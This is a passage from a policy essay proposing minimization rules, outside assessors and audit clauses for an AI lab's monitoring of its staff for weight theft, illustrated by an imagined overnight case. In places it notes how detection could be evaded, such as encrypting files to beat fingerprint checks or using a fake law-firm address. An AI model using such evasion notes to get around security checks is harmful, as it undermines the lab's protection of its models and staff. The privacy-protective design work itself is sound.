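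A report on staff monitoring would need fewer redactions. The number of searches that lacked approval wouldn't help a competitor train a better model, though it might embarrass the lab. The agreement should therefore say that embarrassment is no reason for a redaction. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo already has a similar term, under which OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

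OpenAI's rules about talking to staff would cause more trouble, because few people would report abuse of the monitor under them. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If a researcher said her manager had read her messages, the company she was accusing would be asked to confirm it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list.

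Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. This hampers researchers trying to learn what worries the staff, but it also protects the privacy of employees who never agreed to let outsiders read their conversations. To check how a lab monitors its staff, an assessor would need confidential interviews and search logs much more than access to everyone's messages.

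OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. But by 4 December, Apollo had said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might not reach a firm conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*.

#### Are they independent enough?

Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR's staff are too close to Anthropic's. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees.

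Part of the criticism Gyges made in September has since been addressed. Anthropic has given up its veto over publication, and METR took no payment for its November report. The point about authority is still correct, because METR can publish a finding but can't order Anthropic to act on it. Friendship would also matter more in a review of staff monitoring, where an assessor might have to decide whether a friend had improperly read a colleague's messages.

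#### Do outside checks create another way to leak secrets?

Every assessor is another person who could steal or lose a lab's secrets, and assessors often work with several competing labs. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models in March and tried to reach its internal data in May through a part of its system it had mistakenly exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses. At the FDA, a contractor's mistake made surveillance records public.

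Anthropic has tried to limit this risk. It withholds the design of its models unless someone specifically approves sharing it, because a leak would be very damaging and assessing risk seldom requires that information. The six METR staff are also kept separate from the rest of METR.

An assessor who checks staff monitoring would need even less access, and none to the weights, model designs or research plans. They could work on the lab's computers, see code numbers in place of names, and leave with only totals and a list of broken rules. They would have to read some flagged messages to judge whether reviewers had handled them properly, but a random sample of 50 a year would reveal far less than the security team already sees. The lab should log the assessors' access too. With these limits, two or three assessors would add little to the risk that thousands of employees already pose, and they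 might discover that the monitor's own records were badly protected.

### Choosing an enforcer

The most promising choice is an outside assessor whom the board committee hires and only the committee can dismiss. The assessor would find violations, and the committee would have the authority to correct them. Employees could take complaints to the assessor without going through a manager, and staff representatives could see the full findings with names removed. If the assessor found a breach of privacy or labour law and the committee ignored it, the assessor should be free to tell a regulator.

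Anthropic thinks assessors should eventually be paid from a pooled fund or by the government, but neither source exists yet, so Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work. A lab that pays its own assessor could commit to several years of fees in advance, which would make it harder for the lab to punish the assessor for an unwelcome report.

A determined chief executive could still persuade the board to end the assessor's contract. A lab could accept a duty to disclose this, like the one US public companies have when they change auditors. Those companies must generally announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the former auditor. The lab's staff would then at least know when the checks had stopped.

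## What would a minimization procedure for an AI lab say?

An outside assessor can check a lab's monitoring only against written rules that are precise enough to show when someone has broken them. Published standards for insider-threat programmes supply some of the wording, but they cover how to gather information more than when not to, so most of the limits have to come from surveillance law.

### What the existing standards supply

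US government agencies that handle classified information must run an insider-threat programme that meets 26 minimum standards, explained in the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024). Agencies must be able to record keystrokes, capture screens and copy the full content of emails and chats on classified networks. The guide also lists personnel records that may be useful, including mental health records, complaints about lateness and equal opportunity complaints.

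A lab that copied this part would collect much of the information that minimization rules exist to protect. Most AI researchers, unlike government staff with security clearances, have not accepted intrusive vetting as a condition of their work. The guide does make a good argument for showing reviewers a few personnel records, such as job titles and start dates, because these can explain odd behaviour and avoid an investigation, but that argument doesn't justify including medical histories.

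The guide is more useful on controlling the people who do the monitoring. It tells agencies to write down how staff may request especially sensitive records, and to document every case and the approvals it needed. Several agencies have supervisors, colleagues or outside staff review what the analysts do, a practice the guide calls "Watch the Watchers". The guide also distinguishes lawful whistleblowing from leaking by whether the law allows the recipient to receive the information, which software can often check from an address.

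Carnegie Mellon University's CERT researchers, who have studied more than 3,000 insider incidents, publish a guide for companies. *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) advises organisations to collect only as much data as they need, and to let many departments contribute data but only a small core team see it all together. It also recommends keeping inquiries confidential, because an accusation can ruin a career even after the organisation clears the person. Yet its recommended sources include performance reviews, travel records and chat logs, which the researchers think can reveal "concerning personality traits". A lab can't easily follow all of this advice at once. Collecting less is the better choice, because judging personalities would flag a great many innocent people.

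Baweja and colleagues' checklist for nuclear facilities comes closest to a minimization procedure. They would limit collection to behaviour relevant to security, add safeguards against using the system to target particular people, and have each alert separate what the employee did from what the software inferred. These are sensible aims, but a lab would still have to turn them into rules with deadlines and named decision-makers.

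### The twelve clauses

Section 702 has separate procedures for choosing targets, minimizing what agencies collect and searching it, as ODNI explains. A lab can put all three in one document. In the table, a dagger (†) marks a rule or number with no direct source in a statute or published standard. These are inferences from past failures, and a lab could reasonably choose others.

| Clause | Model rule | Legal rule it borrows | Failure it answers |
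|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Threats | The monitor looks only for theft of model weights or listed secrets, sabotage of models or security systems, falsified safety tests, and helping outsiders do any of these.† The list applies to executives too | A Title III order names the crime | The FDA began with a leak and went on to look for ghostwriting |
| 2. Systems | Covered: work email, chat, shared files, code, agent logs and typed commands. Excluded: personal accounts and devices, keystroke recording, screenshots, and medical or complaint files† | A Title III order names the phone line | The FDA's software captured whatever was on the screen |
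| 3. Reading | The monitor follows written instructions. It discards unread any message to a regulator, the police, Congress, the lab's anonymous channel or a known law firm, after checking attachments for weights† | The NSA must destroy lawyers' messages that have no intelligence value | FDA managers learned which scientists had written to Congress |
| 4. Storage | For a cleared item, only a daily total.† For a flag, a short extract, the file details and a code number | FISA requires agencies to minimize retention | FBI monitoring of its own staff could copy intercepted messages into other records |
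| 5. Deletion | Cleared items: the same day.† Flags cleared without a name: 30 days.† File-access records: one year.† Closed cases: 90 days after notice† | The NSA generally deletes raw messages after five years | A coding error stopped the FBI's automatic deletion |
| 6. Names | Reviewers see a code number until two of them agree that the event may fit a listed threat† | The NSA masks Americans' names | Nearly everyone a monitor flags is innocent |
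| 7. Queries | Nobody searches for a person without a written reason and approval from outside the security team† | The FBI needs prior approval to search for an American | The FBI ran huge batches of searches on a single justification |
| 8. Disclosure | Recipients get only what they need to deal with a listed threat. Human resources gets nothing else, except credible threats of serious violence† | A judge must approve the use in testimony of evidence of another crime under Title III | An FDA contractor put surveillance records online |
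| 9. Notice | The lab tells people within 90 days of closing a case that reviewers learned their name or searched their records | Title III requires notice to people named in the order | A woman could only suspect that an NSA employee was listening to her calls |
| 10. Logging | Software records every search, filter and question to a model, including automatic ones, and keeps the log for six years† | The FBI must record search terms about Americans | The FBI's filter tool left no record |
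| 11. Audits | An outside assessor checks every search for a person and 50 random flags a year,† and tests deletion | The Justice Department audited FBI searches | Auditors who relied on the search log could not see the filter |
| 12. Penalties | Careless staff lose access until they retrain. Deliberate misuse leads to dismissal.† The lab may not use what an improper search finds | Courts can suppress evidence from an improper wiretap | The agents in *Scott* made no attempt to minimize, and the evidence stood |

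The procedure expires after a year unless the board committee renews it, much as the FISA court's approvals do. If it expires, the monitor stops reading staff messages that day, but the deletion dates still apply.

#### Threats and systems

A closed list protects people only if it is hard to add to. The board committee should have to approve any addition, and staff should be told about it before it takes effect. The White House's *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards*, the 2012 memorandum behind the government's programmes, names broad threats such as espionage and violent acts. The FBI's rules on intercepted messages that its staff monitoring picks up are a closer model because they list permitted uses, including insider-threat inquiries, counterintelligence and decisions about who may see classified information. The published version appears to black out part of the list.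 A lab should publish its whole list, because staff need to read the limits to rely on them.

Under clause 1, a leak to the press counts only if it reveals a listed secret. Details of an unreleased model's design might qualify, but a launch date or a quarrel between executives would not.

In the incidents that Gardner and colleagues analysed, insiders most often took data by email (141 cases), followed by removable media (90). That is a good reason for monitoring to cover both. In another 42 cases, the insider simply told someone the information, which no software on a work computer would catch.

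Clause 2, like the proposal from Redwood Research, covers commands because they can move or destroy files. It excludes keystroke recording because that also captures passwords and sentences people delete before sending. A lab that does classified government work would need an exception, since defence contractors must run insider-threat programmes under the government's rules. The lab should limit the exception to the computers used for that work.

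#### Reading, storage and deletion

The attachment check in clause 3 covers only a file's size and whether it matches a digital fingerprint of the weights. A thief could defeat the fingerprint by encrypting the file, but hiding its size would be harder, because a leading model's weights are far larger than any letter to a regulator. An outside lawyer should keep the list of law firms and inspect any oversized attachment. Otherwise a thief could set up a fake law firm website and send files there.

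Cleared flags are deleted after 30 days, which gives the assessor time to draw a sample and reviewers time to correct a mistake. File-access records show which restricted file someone opened or copied, when, and where it went. They are filed under a code number and contain no message text. Gardner and colleagues report that malicious insiders often act within 90 days of leaving, and recommend checking at least the previous 90 days when someone resigns. Keeping these records for a year allows that check and may also reveal someone who copies a little each month.

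The lab keeps the search log longest because the log mainly protects staff from the people doing the monitoring. One NSA employee misused the agency's systems for about five years before anyone noticed, so deleting log entries after two years would have destroyed most of the evidence against him.

The FBI's procedures include some less obvious rules. The bureau must delete information in an audit-only system within a year, and nobody may use that system for investigations. Only technical staff may access backups, and the usual deletion deadlines apply to anything they restore. If the FBI's monitoring of its own staff captures an intercepted message that the bureau would normally have to delete, the bureau may keep it for a permitted use, but the government must explain why in its next quarterly compliance report. A lab could report its own exceptions to the assessor in the same way.

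The National Insider Threat Task Force, by contrast, describes old cases as valuable for understanding later behaviour. Keeping records of confirmed misconduct is reasonable, but keeping them on people the lab has cleared would preserve suspicions that turned out to be wrong.

#### Names and searches

Under clause 6, a reviewer reads the extract, records a verdict before seeing the monitor's, and passes the flag to a second reviewer only if the extract still looks suspicious. The software has to hide names and also usernames in file paths.

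The person who approves searches should report to the board committee. The outside assessor can't have this role, because they would be auditing their own decisions. The FBI's rules for giving prosecutors access to raw intercepted messages are a good model for the request form. A prosecutor must state which system they need, why and for how long, and access ends with the case at the latest. A lab should also require the dates and search terms, so that someone approved to look for one file can't read a whole mailbox.

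Prosecutors can get immediate access if there is an imminent threat to life or of serious property damage, and the FBI must then notify headquarters and its lawyers. A lab needs a similar exception for a theft in progress. Reviewers could search at once, but the approver would have to examine the search within 24 hours.† If the approver rejected it, the lab would lock the results and send them to the assessor.

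Clause 7 also has to apply to the monitor. If a flag caused the monitor to gather the employee's other messages automatically, the lab would be searching that person's messages without anyone having decided to. The monitor may read each new message as it arrives, but it needs approval to go back and collect one person's past messages.

Gardner and colleagues suggest hiding the subject of an inquiry by requesting records for a whole department and then discarding most of them. This protects the suspect from gossip but exposes the suspect's colleagues. Software can hide the subject without exposing the colleagues by searching the records itself and returning only the approved results.

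#### Disclosure and notice

When the FBI shares information collected under Section 702 for law enforcement purposes, it must attach a statement that nobody may use the information in a criminal case without the Attorney General's approval. A lab could attach a similar condition to anything its security team shares internally, naming the threat the information concerns and forbidding other uses. The condition wouldn't bind the police, so the lab should think carefully about what it includes when it refers a case to them.

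Staff need notice before monitoring as well as after it. The National Insider Threat Task Force requires signed agreements and on-screen warnings, but it also says agencies should classify their monitoring plans and hide the detailed logic even from IT staff. A lab can do both by publishing the limits on monitoring and keeping secret the triggers, such as the file size that raises an alarm. The government already publishes redacted minimization procedures, and ODNI says it checks that redactions don't hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment.

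The notice sent afterwards should give the dates, the systems searched, the outcome and a way to complain. The approver may postpone it for 90 days at a time† if it would alert an accomplice. If reviewers clear a flag without learning the person's name, that person gets no notice. Software could send one automatically, but hundreds of innocent people would then learn each year that they had been flagged as suspicious, and a thief could use the notices to work out what triggers an alarm. Annual totals are enough for these cases.

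#### Audits and penalties

The assessor should watch reviewers use the system as well as read its log, and should test whether the monitor's triggers work. Some of the more advanced government programmes use statistics to remove ineffective triggers, according to the National Insider Threat Task Force. A lab has too few real thieves for that, so it would have to simulate thefts and remove the triggers that detected none of them.

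The penalties have to cover the people who ask for searches as well as those who run them. A manager who invents a security reason to investigate a troublesome employee does more wrong than a reviewer who believes it and runs the search. Employees should be able to use anything in the records that helps them, even if the search that found it was improper.

### A large file at night

Maya is a researcher at the imaginary 4,000-person lab. One evening she emails her doctor about a biopsy, then writes to the state Attorney General about a skipped safety test. At 23:40 she starts copying a 600-gigabyte file from a restricted store to an online storage account. The file is a checkpoint, a copy of a model's weights saved during training.

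| Time and event | Who sees what | What the lab deletes |
|---|---|---|
| 21:50. Maya emails her doctor | The monitor reads the message and finds no listed threat. No person sees it | The monitor's copy and any summary, that day |
| 22:20. She emails the Attorney General | Software checks the address and attachments. Neither the monitor nor any person reads the text | The monitoring system's copy, at once |
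| 23:40. She starts copying the file | The monitor sees the file, its size and its destination. It pauses the transfer for an hour† and alerts a reviewer | Nothing yet |
| 23:55. A reviewer looks at the flag | The reviewer sees "employee 3071", the file and the unfamiliar account, and extends the pause. The emails stay hidden | Nothing yet |
| 00:20. A second reviewer agrees that it could be theft | Both reviewers now see Maya's name, job title and team | Nothing yet |
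| 00:35. They phone her | She says her team opened the account that afternoon for backups. The account's registration and her manager's written approval confirm it | Nothing yet |
| 00:50. They release the transfer and close the case | The system log records that two reviewers learned her name | The case file, 90 days after notice, and the access record after a year |
| The next week. Maya gets a notice | She learns what the monitor flagged, who reviewed it and how to complain | Nothing further |

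Maya's original emails stay in her mailbox under the lab's ordinary rules, and the mail server separately records the addresses. That record is the greatest danger to her. A reviewer who saw that she had written to the Attorney General 80 minutes before copying the weights might conclude that she was stealing them as evidence or for revenge, although the two events are unrelated. The lab therefore has to remove exempt addresses from any mail log that reviewers or investigators can search, as well as from the monitor.

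If nobody at the lab recognised the account, the reviewers would keep the transfer paused and ask for approval to search Maya's file transfers and any messages that mention the account over the past 14 days. The approver could grant that without opening the rest of her mailbox. The search would miss the email about the biopsy because it doesn't mention the account, and it would skip the letter to the Attorney General because the address is exempt. If the results pointed to theft, the police would get Maya's name, the transfer record and the relevant messages. The lab's procedure couldn't stop them from seeking a warrant for the whole mailbox.

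The case is harder if Maya copies records of the skipped test to support her complaint. Ordinary test results are not listed secrets, so the monitor should ignore them. But if the records also describe the model's design, flagging the copy would be correct. An outside lawyer should then decide what the security team may see, because the team would otherwise have to read the complaint to learn why she took the records. The lab could protect the design details without punishing her for the complaint.

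### What the limits cost

#### Slower investigations

Maya's transfer was delayed for 70 minutes. Without the procedure, one reviewer who could see her name immediately might have phoned her within ten minutes and let her go to bed. Real thefts would also take longer to investigate, because each new suspect requires another request. If each approval took two hours, following a trail through four people would add eight hours to the investigation.

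Pausing the transfer prevents much of the harm from this delay, since a thief gains nothing while the copying is stopped. Pausing doesn't help if the thief already has the file or is photographing a screen. The emergency exception covers some of these cases, but a lab that uses it every week no longer requires prior approval in practice. The assessor should report how often reviewers use the exception.

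#### Lost evidence of slow plots

Gardner and colleagues describe a systems administrator who feared losing her job and planted a logic bomb, code that destroys data when a set condition occurs. It would have damaged more than 70 servers, and it went undiscovered for 14 months. By then, the model procedure would have deleted the access records from the first two months. The history of changes to the code might have survived, because software teams normally keep it for their own reasons, but an insider who only reads and copies files leaves no such history.

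A lab can estimate how much accuracy it loses by deleting cleared flags. In the earlier example, the monitor flags 1% of innocent staff each month and catches 90% of malicious insiders over a year. Suppose the false flags are random and each insider is equally likely to be flagged every month. About 25 of the 3,998 innocent employees would then get two or more flags in a year, as would 1.3 of the two insiders on average. Looking only at people with repeated flags would raise the share of correct suspicions from about one in 270 to one in 20. Deleting flags after 30 days, as in the model procedure, loses most of that advantage.

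The advantage shrinks quickly if the false flags are not random. If the same 40 night workers triggered the monitor every month and caused all 480 false flags, all 40 would have repeated flags. About one in 32 people with repeated flags would then be correctly flagged, and the lab would keep returning to the same innocent people. A lab should find out which pattern its monitor follows before deciding to keep flags for longer.

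Supporters of longer retention can also point to cases where an organisation missed a series of warnings. Gardner and colleagues describe an insider who disabled antivirus software, installed malware and planted a logic bomb on an important server. Her employer treated these as isolated events and investigated none of them. But all three were changes to computer systems, so a lab could connect similar events without keeping anyone's email.

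#### Staff time

Reviewing the example's 480 flags already takes about 160 hours a year. The table estimates what the procedure would add if one flag in ten went to a second reviewer and 12 led to a search. All the figures are invented.

| Extra task | Amount | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Second reviews | 48 at 30 minutes | 24 |
| Search requests and approvals | 12 at 3 hours | 36 |
| Notices | 48 at 30 minutes | 24 |
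| Checks of random flags | 50 at 30 minutes | 25 |
| Checks of searches | 12 at 2 hours | 24 |
| Deletion tests | 4 at 8 hours | 32 |
| Total | | 165 |

The procedure would roughly double the time spent on flags, but the total would still be only about two months' work for one person. Keeping reviewers and an approver available at night would take considerably more staff time, because several people would have to share the shifts. The lab would also have to build software that reliably masks names and deletes linked records, which the FBI's experience suggests is harder than it sounds.

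### Stricter and looser versions

Labs could reasonably disagree about several of these choices. A lab with no unreleased models worth stealing has less reason to read messages at all, and a lab that foreign intelligence services are targeting has a better case for keeping records longer.

| Choice | Stricter lab | Model procedure | Looser lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material the monitor reads | Commands and file transfers only | Also work email and chat | Also screen recordings of staff with access to weights |
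| Flags cleared without a name | Deletes them the same day | Deletes them after 30 days | Keeps a count under each code number for a year |
| File-access records | 90 days | One year | Three years |
| Approval of searches | Two people outside the security team | One person outside it | The head of security, with an audit afterwards |
| Unrelated misconduct | Acts only on an imminent threat to life | Acts on credible threats of serious violence | Acts on any serious crime, if an independent person approves |
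| Notice | Everyone the monitor flagged | People whose names reviewers learned | Only people the lab disciplines |

The stricter lab would lose its best chance of catching secrets sent by email. In return, its staff could write to one another without software screening every message, and its reviewers would never see a medical diagnosis in an extract. This approach could work well if few people can access the model weights and the lab controls every way of copying them.

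The looser lab's choice to let the head of security approve searches is the hardest to defend. It would save perhaps an hour or two per search, but the head of security would be judging requests from their own team. Keeping a count of flags is easier to justify, because it preserves most of the evidence of repeated suspicion without keeping any messages. But someone who works nights could be flagged for their hours, and the count could stay on their record for a year, so reviewers should also see how often other people with similar hours trigger the monitor.

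A lab could apply the looser retention rules to the 100 people who can copy the weights and the stricter reading rules to the other 3,900. The first group would know about the extra monitoring before accepting that access, and anyone who objected could ask for work that didn't require access. Executives who can override security controls belong in the first group, even if they never work with the weights.
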